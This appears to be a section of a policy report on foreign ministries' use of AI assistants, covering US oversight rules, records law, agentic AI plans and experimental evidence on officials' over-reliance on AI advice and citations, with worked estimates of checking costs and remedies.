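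- AI-generated content significantly influences a decision.
- A reader could reasonably mistake it for human work.
- No expert on the subject has reviewed it.
- A legal or ethical obligation requires disclosure.

The rule about expert review is the most useful for clearance. With a note that nobody who knows B's maritime law has read the paragraph on coastal waters, the desk officer's colleagues know where to look. Such a note would be equally useful in a brief written entirely by hand. A label such as "written with AI" gives them little help in deciding what to check after she has rewritten half the brief.

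For high-stakes texts, a ministry can add a second reader, who should see the question and the sources before the draft. Someone who reads the draft first is more likely to look for evidence that it is right and less likely to ask what it left out. A second reading takes another officer's time, so a ministry might reserve it for texts that commit the government or that it can't easily withdraw.

Communications specialists writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) would go further and keep AI out of such texts. They sort tasks into three groups. AI can do repetitive, low-stakes work if a person reviews it. People work with AI on complex tasks and refine its output. High-stakes decisions, sensitive communications and anything that could damage a reputation remain "human only". Sorting tasks this way is hard because B's minister could read a concession into a seemingly routine line about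 repair permits.

How much checking is practical also depends on the number of texts. Slunkin reports that the British Foreign Office has a tool that drafts replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents, and that officers "quickly approve or edit" the drafts. Quick approval is reasonable there because the right answer is usually known and the traveller can write back, but a brief has neither of these safeguards.

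The State Department faces the same pressure when it reviews old cables for release. In the department's *AI For Declassification* (2024), officials call manual review unsustainable because the number of cables keeps growing. One way to cope is to have people read the cases the software marks as uncertain. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

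### What the rules require

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on areas such as civil rights, access to employment or government services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. AI that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

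For high-impact AI, agencies must do the following:

- test the system before deployment and monitor it afterwards
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get the signature of the person who accepts the risk
- train the people who operate the system and assess whether they can interpret its output
- ensure suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
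- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

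OMB also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the United States and the enforcement of sanctions. A brief on country B would probably fall outside the category, although someone could argue that undersea cables are critical infrastructure. The list also includes translation that directly informs an agency decision, so a machine translation of B's annex might count as high-impact even if the summary based on it does not.

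The phrase "a principal basis" is the hardest to apply. The director could say that he relied on the brief, his own experience and a telephone call to the embassy, so the assistant's output was only one input. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. But it also recognises that officials may not know how much AI influenced them, in which case they can't reliably say whether the rule applies.

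M-25-21 does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, for which the government has separate policies. An assistant that searched classified cables would probably fall under those policies.

The State Department's AI rules are in volume 20 of its Foreign Affairs Manual. The Department released its AI policy in April 2023, according to its *Piloting Machine Learning for FOIA* (2023). Section 20 FAM 201.1-3(F) sets requirements for the "owners" of AI use cases, who must ensure that each use follows Department and federal policy. The Department's *Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024) describes these rules and an annual inventory of uses. OMB has since replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, but according to the plan, the Department updates 20 FAM 201 as federal requirements change. The owner is responsible for the tool's compliance, while the officials who clear and sign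 a brief are still responsible for its contents.

The Australian guidance, dated March and April 2026, sets a simpler rule that people must always make the final decision. Digital Watch reports that staff must complete a course before using AI tools and must register certain uses that involve personal, sensitive, classified or protected information. The department says it has limited AI to low-risk uses. Its rule covers every decision, far more than OMB's test does, but a signature is enough to satisfy it on paper. OMB's test is harder to satisfy that way because it concerns what the decision was based on.

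The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can override them and remain aware of automation bias. The Act classifies systems used to examine visa applications or decide on promotions as high-risk, but it does not list systems used for ministerial briefs. Under the British government's 2025 *AI Playbook*, civil servants should keep meaningful human control at the right stages, and each department has to work out which stages those are.

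### StateChat and the promotion panels

In a June 2025 cable, the State Department announced that StateChat would pick the Foreign Service officers who sit on the Foreign Service Selection Boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI*. The board members, not StateChat, review staff every year and decide whether to promote them and where to move them.

A chatbot is an odd replacement for managers in choosing panel members, though there is a case for replacing them, since filling the panels is tedious and a manager can favour friends. If the Department had fixed criteria, such as rank and field of work, an ordinary database query could have listed the eligible officers, and a lottery could have chosen among them. Anyone could check the query and observe the lottery. A language model may give a different list when someone repeats the request, and it can't reliably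 make a random draw. If StateChat instead judged who would make a good panel member, it was making a personnel judgement.

Citations could have shown that each officer StateChat chose had the right rank, but not why it chose that officer over hundreds of others with the same rank.

It is unclear whether M-25-21's human review requirements covered this use. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for promotions or for reassigning workers to new tasks, but does not mention choosing the members of a promotion panel. The Department could argue that people still made every promotion decision. An officer who missed a promotion could answer that the outcome depends on who sits on the panel, and that serving on one is itself a new task. The officer's reading seems closer to the rule's purpose. Even if the requirements applied, the Department had until April 2026,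 well after the announcement, to document the required practices.

StateChat had gone from being used to find and summarise information to being used in a personnel decision, which required no change to the software. Each new use therefore needs its own approval, even when the tool is already approved. OMB's rules are sound on this point because they apply to use cases, but they help only if someone notices that a use is new.

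### Which prompts and outputs become records

An officer who missed a promotion that year might want to see the prompt used to select her promotion panel. Whether it still exists depends partly on whether the Department treated it as a federal record, because agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule. The National Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* on 21 August 2026, more than a year after the panel announcement.

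Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on whether officials rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, circulate it or save it in an agency system. The table applies these tests to the desk officer, as if she worked for a US department.

| Material | Likely a record? |
|---|---|
| An early question about B whose answer she never used | No |
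| A prompt she saved in the department's system and sent to a colleague | Yes |
| An answer she saved there and used in the brief | Yes |
| A meeting summary that she circulated | Yes |
| Meeting notes that she kept only to refresh her memory | No |
| A log of all her questions that nobody consults | No |
| The same log, after the department uses it to investigate her | Yes |

Agencies don't have to keep every record for long. They can destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days and have no financial or legal duty to keep, when they no longer need it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. The prompt and the assistant's first draft could both count as intermediary records once the brief is finished. The ordinary rules for that type of document apply to the brief, and the use of AI is "secondary".

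Cables can last much longer than the questions diplomats ask an assistant when drafting them. The State Department describes cables as among the most historically significant records it produces. Its staff must not destroy permanent records, which eventually go to the National Archives. Decades from now, a historian may therefore be able to read a cable but not the question that shaped it.

Several of the National Archives' reasons for keeping records apply here, including the needs of officials' successors and scrutiny by Congress. Suppose the brief on B says nothing about the 12-mile rule, and a repair ship later gets into trouble near the coast. The next desk officer and any investigators will want to know whether the previous officer saw the annex and thought it unimportant, or whether the search missed it. They can find out from the prompt and the list of retrieved passages, but not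 from the finished brief.

The National Archives gives the example that an agency may decide that staff handling freedom of information requests must keep the prompts they used to search for documents, because the agency may have to describe the search in a formal declaration. The same reasoning supports keeping the prompts used to prepare a ministerial brief.

Keeping every prompt would be excessive. Any foreign intelligence service would be interested in a record of officials' half-formed questions. Officers who expect Congress to read their questions may ask fewer of them, or use a private chatbot at home.

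A reasonable compromise would be to attach a short note to each important brief. It could give the question, the files searched, the passages retrieved, the model and the date. Nobody can count on repeating the search from the prompt alone, because the files will have changed and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. The National Archives doesn't treat unmodified commercial software as a record, so the agency has no duty under this guidance to preserve it.

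### Assistance, simulations or agents

Some practitioners want AI only as an assistant. In 2014 the Islamic State seized Iraq's Mosul Dam, and analysts feared a collapse could kill millions. In *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, Siddiqui (2026) describes becoming water-security adviser to the senior US commander. She was the only environment and science officer in the country, and there were no army hydrologists there. She interpreted pressure readings with physics and calculus she had not used for years, and briefed the commander daily.

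Her story is a good argument for having a knowledgeable person present who can explain a risk and take responsibility for the advice. It is a weaker argument against AI, since an assistant that retrieved engineering manuals could have helped her with the half-forgotten physics. Siddiqui doesn't reject such help. She argues that AI can make diplomats' work easier but can't replace them.

The communications specialists in The Foreign Service Journal say that junior staff learn by drafting and redrafting press releases and talking points. If AI does this work, those staff may eventually reach senior posts without understanding what goes into the texts they approve. Every check described above depends on people who could have written the brief themselves, so a ministry has reason to keep some drafting by hand even when the assistant is faster.

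Slunkin wants AI to propose options and simulate negotiations. Before treaty talks, diplomats could try American proposals on models of the other side's negotiators to test arguments and look for compromises. At a more advanced stage, diplomats could practise against a "virtual twin" of their counterpart, or two agents could negotiate thousands of times. Slunkin imagines the software reporting that citing a 1963 treaty, together with proposals on oil and prisoners, makes a deal 34 percent more likely.

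Practising against a simulated minister can be useful even if the real one behaves differently, because it can expose a weak argument in private. The 34 percent is much harder to defend. It would measure how often simulated negotiators agreed, and no cited passage could show that real ones would do the same. A ministry could test the method on talks that ended after the model's training cut-off, by checking whether the simulation predicts which proposals the other side accepted. Until the ministry has done this test, the software should show the arguments without the percentage.

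Pérez-Hernández claims more modestly that simulation shows what delegations have consistently done in similar situations. He has larger ambitions for agents. In his NYU Center on International Cooperation essay, he describes agents that deliver a briefing at 7 a.m. without being asked, follow parallel meetings, and warn a diplomat that a draft contradicts a statement made two months earlier. He estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could cover what used to take fifteen.

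The warning about the contradictory statement is the best part of this proposal, because an officer can't ask about something she doesn't know exists. But an agent that selects what to report also partly determines what she asks about, since she is unlikely to look for a development that her morning briefing leaves out. If three people did the work of fifteen, each would also have five times as much material to judge. Pérez-Hernández insists that none of these outputs is final, and he recommends pilots in low-stakes settings, designed to fail safely. These pilots should count what the agents missed as well as the errors in what they delivered.

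All three camps would leave the decision to a person, but they differ on how much of the preparation that person can delegate and still be able to judge the result. There is no general answer, because an officer who has followed B for ten years can safely delegate more than one who arrived last month.

### The State Department's plans for agents

In early 2026, Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, said, "We're going to roll out agentic AI" (FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*). The Department's 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any agents. In April, Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said the work was still "at an exploration stage" (FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’*, 2026).

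The State Department's first examples of uses for agents are administrative. Fletcher wants an agent that tells an employee how much leave she has and then files the leave slip in another system, according to Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks*. Ritualo's example is moving diplomats to new posts with their children and pets, which involves dozens of the Department's systems. She wants employees to understand that they are responsible for the actions and outcomes, and the Department to be able to monitor what an agent decides and why. FedScoop reports that agents could stress-test policies, but policy staff would still make foreign policy decisions.

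The Department's July 2026 playbook includes an example closer to diplomatic work, in which a diplomat is drafting a cable about visa policy. Without being asked, one agent points out relevant guidance, another checks related cables and a third suggests formatting, according to IBTimes UK. The agents make no foreign policy decision. But if the second agent misses a cable that contradicts the draft, the diplomat may never find out, whereas she would probably notice wrong dates on a leave slip.

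To be responsible for an outcome, an employee also needs a chance to prevent it. If an agent asked for her approval at every step of a relocation, across dozens of systems, she would soon approve without reading. It would be better for the agent to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, such as giving up a lease or sending a child's medical file to a school, and to log the rest. When the agent is helping with a cable, it needs her approval before sending it.

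## Over-reliance by officials

An official's approval of an assistant's answer protects a ministry only if she would reject a wrong one. It is hard to tell from outside how often officials do this, because an approved brief looks the same whether or not anyone questioned it. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are easiest to compare as rates:

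over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

An officer who accepts every answer has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 0%, and an officer who refuses to use the assistant has the reverse. Each gets a perfect rate on one measure without exercising any judgement, so a ministry needs to know both.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected 28% of the right advice (20.8/75), which is under-reliance, and accepted 61% of the wrong advice ((25 − 9.7)/25), which is over-reliance. About 64% of their final decisions were right, fewer than the 75% they would have got right by accepting all the advice.

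The risk of doubting correct answers is a poor reason for diplomats to accept everything an assistant writes. Accepting a wrong sentence puts a false statement in the brief. A diplomat who doubts a correct sentence usually opens the source or telephones a colleague, which takes time but seldom introduces an error.

Many studies measure something else. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it:

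weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an officer expects country B to reply in 10 days, the assistant suggests 20, and she settles on 15, the weight is 0.5. Both measures show influence but not whether it was harmful, because people should switch when the advice is better than their own answer.

Automation bias, the tendency behind much over-reliance, leads to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The desk officer who never hears of B's annex on coastal waters makes an error of omission. This is one of the likelier mistakes in diplomatic work, but most of the experiments below measure only errors of commission.

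### Why people accept wrong answers

Time pressure is the most obvious cause of over-reliance, and an assistant doesn't necessarily relieve it. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2026) accepts the common complaint that time saved on drafting cables is taken up by more reporting requirements. If an officer has to write five briefs a day instead of two, she has less time to check each one.

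Fluent prose is another cause of over-reliance. In The Foreign Service Journal's *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy* (2026), Kelsey Atherton, an editor who covered military technology for more than a decade, says, "Automation makes what it automates opaque and then invisible." Atherton warns that political officers may think their information is more complete and accurate than it is, and that the authoritative tone of AI reinforces this. The assistant writes its inventions as smoothly as its facts, so its drafts lack the signs of uncertainty that a tired colleague's draft often contains.

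A good record so far can also make an official less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study described below, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The errors that a better assistant still makes may therefore be more dangerous. Suppose one assistant is wrong 10% of the time and officials accept 30% of its errors, while a better one is wrong 2% of the time and officials accept 80% of its errors. Officials would then accept 3 errors per 100 statements from the first assistant and 1.6 from the second. The second is still the better choice, but it reduces accepted errors by only about half, even though it makes 80% fewer errors.

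Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was always right for one group and always wrong for another.

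| | Persuaded by the always-right chatbot | Persuaded by the always-wrong chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no useful difference. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance was high from the start, rather than growing as a chatbot proved helpful, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, participants trusted the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion.

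These percentages should not be applied directly to diplomats. The first experiment used 123 psychology students. The questions were so hard that an earlier group had averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so the participants had little knowledge to help them resist the chatbots' arguments. The chatbots were also arguing for a set answer, which a ministry's assistant is not instructed to do. The lack of feedback does apply to diplomats. If a brief misjudges why B changed its permit rules, the officer may never find out, or may find out only after she has moved to another post.

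### Experiments on national security judgements

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment close to foreign policy. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each. After the person's first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification, and the person could switch. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

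The predicted chance of switching after AI advice depended on people's background in AI, measured by an index of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% among those with the least background, 25% around the middle of the range and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

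If the curve held in a ministry, a short introduction to AI could move wary officers towards the overconfidence of people with moderate knowledge of it. But the researchers did not assign anyone a background in AI, so other differences between people who know a lot about AI and those who don't could explain the curve. The curve is also fairly flat, with nine points between its highest and lowest values. It combines switching after right and wrong advice, so it does not give an over-reliance rate.

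Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. For each correct answer in five practice rounds, people switched their answers after AI advice about one percentage point less often. They switched 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Diplomats would probably show both patterns, relying on the assistant most for countries they know least, but this is an inference from an experiment in which people looked at pictures of wings.

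Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets were predicted to follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores.

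Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training in decision-making and AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their analysis, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI is not an obvious explanation. Cadets may have tried harder at a military task, or people may have grown warier of AI in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets did take the adviser's testing into account, switching nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

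Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both groups. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of cases and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. The shares for the public were 45.1% and 9.0%. These are shares of all such cases, so they are lower than the rates defined above. Cadets were harder to mislead than the public, but no better at accepting right advice.

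The cadets resemble diplomats more closely than the general public does, since they are preparing for government careers in which they will answer for their decisions. The task is a weaker match for a desk officer's work, because she has hours rather than seconds and can open the source. But respondents had a guide showing exactly which aircraft features to compare, and she has no guide to which sentence in a cable an assistant has misread.

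### Two accidents

Both kinds of error have had fatal results in government service. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid meant to help tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely, so the organisation as well as the individual operators relied too much on the machine.

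In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it. A rule to distrust the machine would not have made that accident less likely.

Neither case involved a language model or a written brief, and both crews had very little time. The ministry's equivalent of the Patriot default is a workflow that sends a draft to clearance unless somebody objects.

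### Advice that agrees with the official

Professionals do not always defer to machines. *'Just like I thought'* tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

This is encouraging when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it doesn't help when both are wrong in the same way, because the recommendation then looks like independent confirmation. An ambassador who already thinks B's minister is stalling would be unlikely to question an assistant that lists only the meetings the minister cancelled.

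Prejudice can also lead people to rely too much on advice. In two experiments on predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no general automation bias when the prediction contradicted other evidence. But they tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. There was no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. Embassy staff with a low opinion of their host government could similarly accept unfavourable summaries more readily than favourable ones, whether an AI assistant or a person wrote them.

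Of the groups here, police officers are the most like diplomats in that they are working officials with discretion. But the police officers had their own intuition to compare with the advice. A diplomat who arrived in B last month may have none, and would be asking the assistant for that reason.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations let readers check an answer, but they also reassure readers who don't check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came from ChatGPT and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants were given relevant web pages as citations, while others were given citations picked at random from those for other people's questions.

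Participants trusted answers more when they had citations. The researchers report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any. Hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, so participants may have read the cited pages for even fewer answers.

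People who checked the answers also trusted them less. Checking may reveal bad sources, or people may check only when they are already suspicious. The second explanation would be worse for a ministry, because it implies that convincing wrong answers go unchecked.

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues measured stated trust among paid volunteers, using questions with little at stake. Diplomats have stronger reasons to check, so the 9.8% figure can't be used to estimate how often they do. But they are also busier, and numbered references probably reassure them too. A ministry could use its own logs to measure how often officers open cited passages.

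Opening the source is not always enough either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a diplomat using a retrieval-grounded assistant. The researchers built a dermatology assistant that searched guidelines and a textbook and cited the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its cited texts, judged whether each text supported that answer, and could then change their own.

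Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The results are more revealing for cases in which the physician and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| | No citation seemed to support the assistant | At least one citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong: she adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
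| Assistant wrong, physician right: she gave up her own answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The physicians almost always rejected the assistant's wrong answers when its citations looked irrelevant. They accepted about two thirds of them when the citations looked relevant, even though they had just read the texts with the relevant sentences highlighted. Chanda and colleagues explain that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Similarly, the meeting record that the assistant cited for B's motives is on the right subject but doesn't establish what those motives were.

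The physicians had good reason to consider the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of them saw at least one supporting citation and 66% of the time when they did not. Because it was usually sensible to trust a supported answer, the supported answers that were wrong were hard to catch.

The figures for wrong advice rest on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the real gap between 8% and 65% could be much narrower or wider. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without citations and no group that reconsidered without help, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the citations. The participants were qualified specialists using a retrieval-based assistant, which makes the result more relevant to diplomats than results from studies of students or aviation.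 Diplomats might do worse, because a desk officer may have no view of B's current rules before she reads the assistant's answer, whereas a dermatologist has already seen hundreds of rashes.

### What checking costs

Officials skip checks partly because checking can use up the time the assistant saves. Suppose a brief takes 60 minutes by hand. With the assistant it takes 10 minutes plus the time to check 12 claims. If each check takes c minutes, then:

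minutes saved = 60 − (10 + 12 × c) = 50 − 12c

If the officer takes 3 minutes to check each claim, she saves 14 minutes, but if she takes 5, she loses 10. She breaks even at a little over 4 minutes a claim, so whether the assistant saves time depends on how quickly the software shows her the right sentence in the source.

Now suppose that each claim is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. If nobody checks, the chance of at least one error in the brief is:

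1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

| What the officer does | Total time | Time saved | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 31% |
| Checks the 4 most important claims, 5 minutes each | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 22% |
| Checks all 12 claims, 3 minutes each | 46 minutes | 14 minutes | 0%, if she misses nothing |
| Checks all 12 claims, 5 minutes each | 70 minutes | −10 minutes | 0%, if she misses nothing |

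An officer who writes 200 briefs a year without checking them saves 167 hours, but about 61 of the briefs contain an error. Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on what they are. A wrong date for B's last election is embarrassing, while a wrong statement of B's permit rules could cause trouble for a repair ship. Checking only four claims leaves a 22% chance of an error in the brief, but it may be the best choice if those are the claims the minister will say aloud.

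Even a real check misses some errors. If the officer catches 70% of them, the chance that at least one remains in the brief is about 10%. The risk is similar when she writes a brief without the assistant. If 1% of her own claims are wrong, 11% of those briefs would contain at least one error.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. If the search misses the 2026 note, every claim that depends on B's current position may be wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more briefs are entirely correct than if errors were independent, but the faulty ones contain more errors.

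Checking is tedious for an officer because it usually finds no errors. If 3% of claims are wrong and each takes 3 minutes to check, she spends an hour and 40 minutes on average for every error she finds. Doing the thirtieth check as carefully as the first takes some discipline. This may be why some StateChat users complained about the time they spent verifying answers.

Users are also poor judges of the time they save. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which experienced software developers using AI believed they were working 20% faster but took 19% longer. AI coding tools have changed a great deal since, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is a better reason for caution, because a ministry that relies on staff surveys could also overestimate the time saved.

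### Losing the people who can check

In that essay, Dan Spokojny argues that the experts best able to correct an assistant "may also be the most expendable," because their knowledge of history and precedent looks easy to replace with a machine. He considers political appointees safer because a chatbot cannot replace their authority to make decisions. fp21, which publishes the essay, campaigns for reform of American foreign policy institutions, and Spokojny has long criticised the State Department for undervaluing expertise.

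The mechanism Spokojny describes is plausible. A budget office can count the hours an assistant saves, but it can't easily count the errors an experienced officer would have caught. If it dismisses her, nothing visibly goes wrong at first because the remaining staff are less likely to notice errors. Spokojny also quotes a Belfer Center prediction that AI could reduce the staff of foreign ministries "to a bare minimum" within fifteen to twenty years. This prediction doesn't show that ministries are already replacing experts with AI.

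He also worries that people who keep their jobs will lose their skills. He cites a Swiss study of nearly 700 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. He also cites a Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon survey of 319 knowledge workers in which higher confidence in AI went with less critical thinking. In an MIT experiment, measurements of the brain's electrical activity suggested that people made less mental effort while using AI.

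These findings deserve attention, but as Spokojny describes them, they do not establish that skills decline, and his term "cognitive decline" overstates them. The Swiss study and the survey report correlations, which may arise because people who dislike careful thinking use AI more. Any tool that does part of a task would probably lower mental effort during it.

Some evidence suggests a lower risk of over-reliance. West Point cadets had more experience with AI than the public and were less easily misled by it. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people with the strongest AI background were the least likely to switch their answers. Of the 46 physicians, 37 became more accurate with the assistant and only one became less accurate. But none of this shows that people keep their unaided skills after years of using an assistant. The physicians' improvement was measured while they could see the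 assistant's answer.

A 2024 review of many experiments, which Spokojny also cites, found that people working with AI did better than the average person, but significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pairs did well at creating content and badly at making decisions. This suggests that assistants would be most useful for drafting, which is also work that junior diplomats learn from.

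Diplomats rotate often, which complicates the concern about over-reliance. The official who knew a country's permit rules may have left the desk two years ago, so without an assistant, the person answering is often a newcomer with a folder of documents rather than an expert. An assistant that shows its sources can help the newcomer learn the file, provided that she reads them.

A ministry can measure whether its officers' skills are fading. If each officer wrote one brief a month without the assistant and a specialist graded it without knowing who wrote it, a decline would show up over a year or two. In the example above, each of these briefs takes 50 extra minutes, which adds up to 10 hours per officer per year, plus the grading. Part of that time is practice the officer needs anyway.

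### Remedies and what they cost

Feedback has the clearest measured effect on over-reliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it more than halved the influence of the chatbot that was always wrong. Ministries can give feedback the same day on whether the assistant reported a cable accurately, which covers most of the statements in a brief. Feedback on forecasts has to wait until the outcome is known.

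Planted errors are one way to do this. A trainer takes a draft, changes a few facts or citations, gives it to an officer to check and then shows her what she missed. The exercise also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

If officers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 9 real ones in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 12 real errors, so about 3 remain. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A trainer who only changes dates will overestimate how many real errors officers catch, because omissions and lost caveats are harder to notice. A planted error could also end up in a real brief, so the exercise should use only practice drafts that can't enter the clearance system. Officers may resent the exercise if their managers use the scores against them.

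Statements of uncertainty take very little effort to read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such statements helped people recognise unreliable advice, made them deliberate more and reduced over-reliance. The benefit depends on whether the warnings appear in the right places. Suppose the software marks 3 of the 12 claims in a brief as doubtful and the officer checks only those, at 3 minutes each. If those three account for two thirds of the expected errors, the chance of an error in the finished brief falls from 31% to about 11%. If the software marks claims at random, the chance falls only to 24%, and the marks give the officer a reason not to check the other nine. A ministry should therefore compare the warnings with known errors before it shows them to anyone.

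Explanations of the assistant's reasoning have a weaker record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the findings on them as conflicting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A display that only raises or lowers officers' trust in every answer will reduce one kind of error, accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, while increasing the other.

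Training is popular with ministries, but the evidence for it is mixed. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but can't separate its effect from other factors. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made clinicians less accurate despite their training in AI. Giving each of the 62,000 StateChat users one hour of training would take about as much time as the Department says the tool saves in three weeks. An hour spent finding planted errors in cables seems more likely to help than an hour of slides about hallucination, but confirming this would take a trial that randomly assigned officers to one or the other.

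A forced delay makes the officer wait, or write down her own view, before the software shows its suggestion. The physicians in the experiment all committed to an answer first. That step clearly did not protect them by itself, though they might have given in to wrong advice even more often without it. If 10,000 people each waited five minutes once a week, the ministry would lose 833 hours a week. A delay makes more sense before the recommendation in a high-stakes brief than before every search, because officers who had to wait that often would soon spend the time on other tasks, such as email.

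Sampling audits look at finished work. A reviewer takes briefs at random, checks their claims against the sources and records which errors the officers accepted. This shows how people behave under real deadlines, which a training exercise can't. But errors are rare, so measuring over-reliance this way takes a great many claims. If officers accept about 60% of wrong claims, an auditor needs roughly 92 wrong claims to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points:

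n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

If 3% of the assistant's claims are wrong, an auditor has to check about 3,000 claims to find 92 errors, which takes about 150 hours at 3 minutes per claim. The auditor has to check the assistant's original drafts, because errors that officers corrected no longer appear in the finished briefs. Planting 92 errors in practice drafts gives an estimate with much less work. A ministry could use planted errors to measure how well its officers check, and a smaller audit of real briefs to see whether they check at all when they are short of time.
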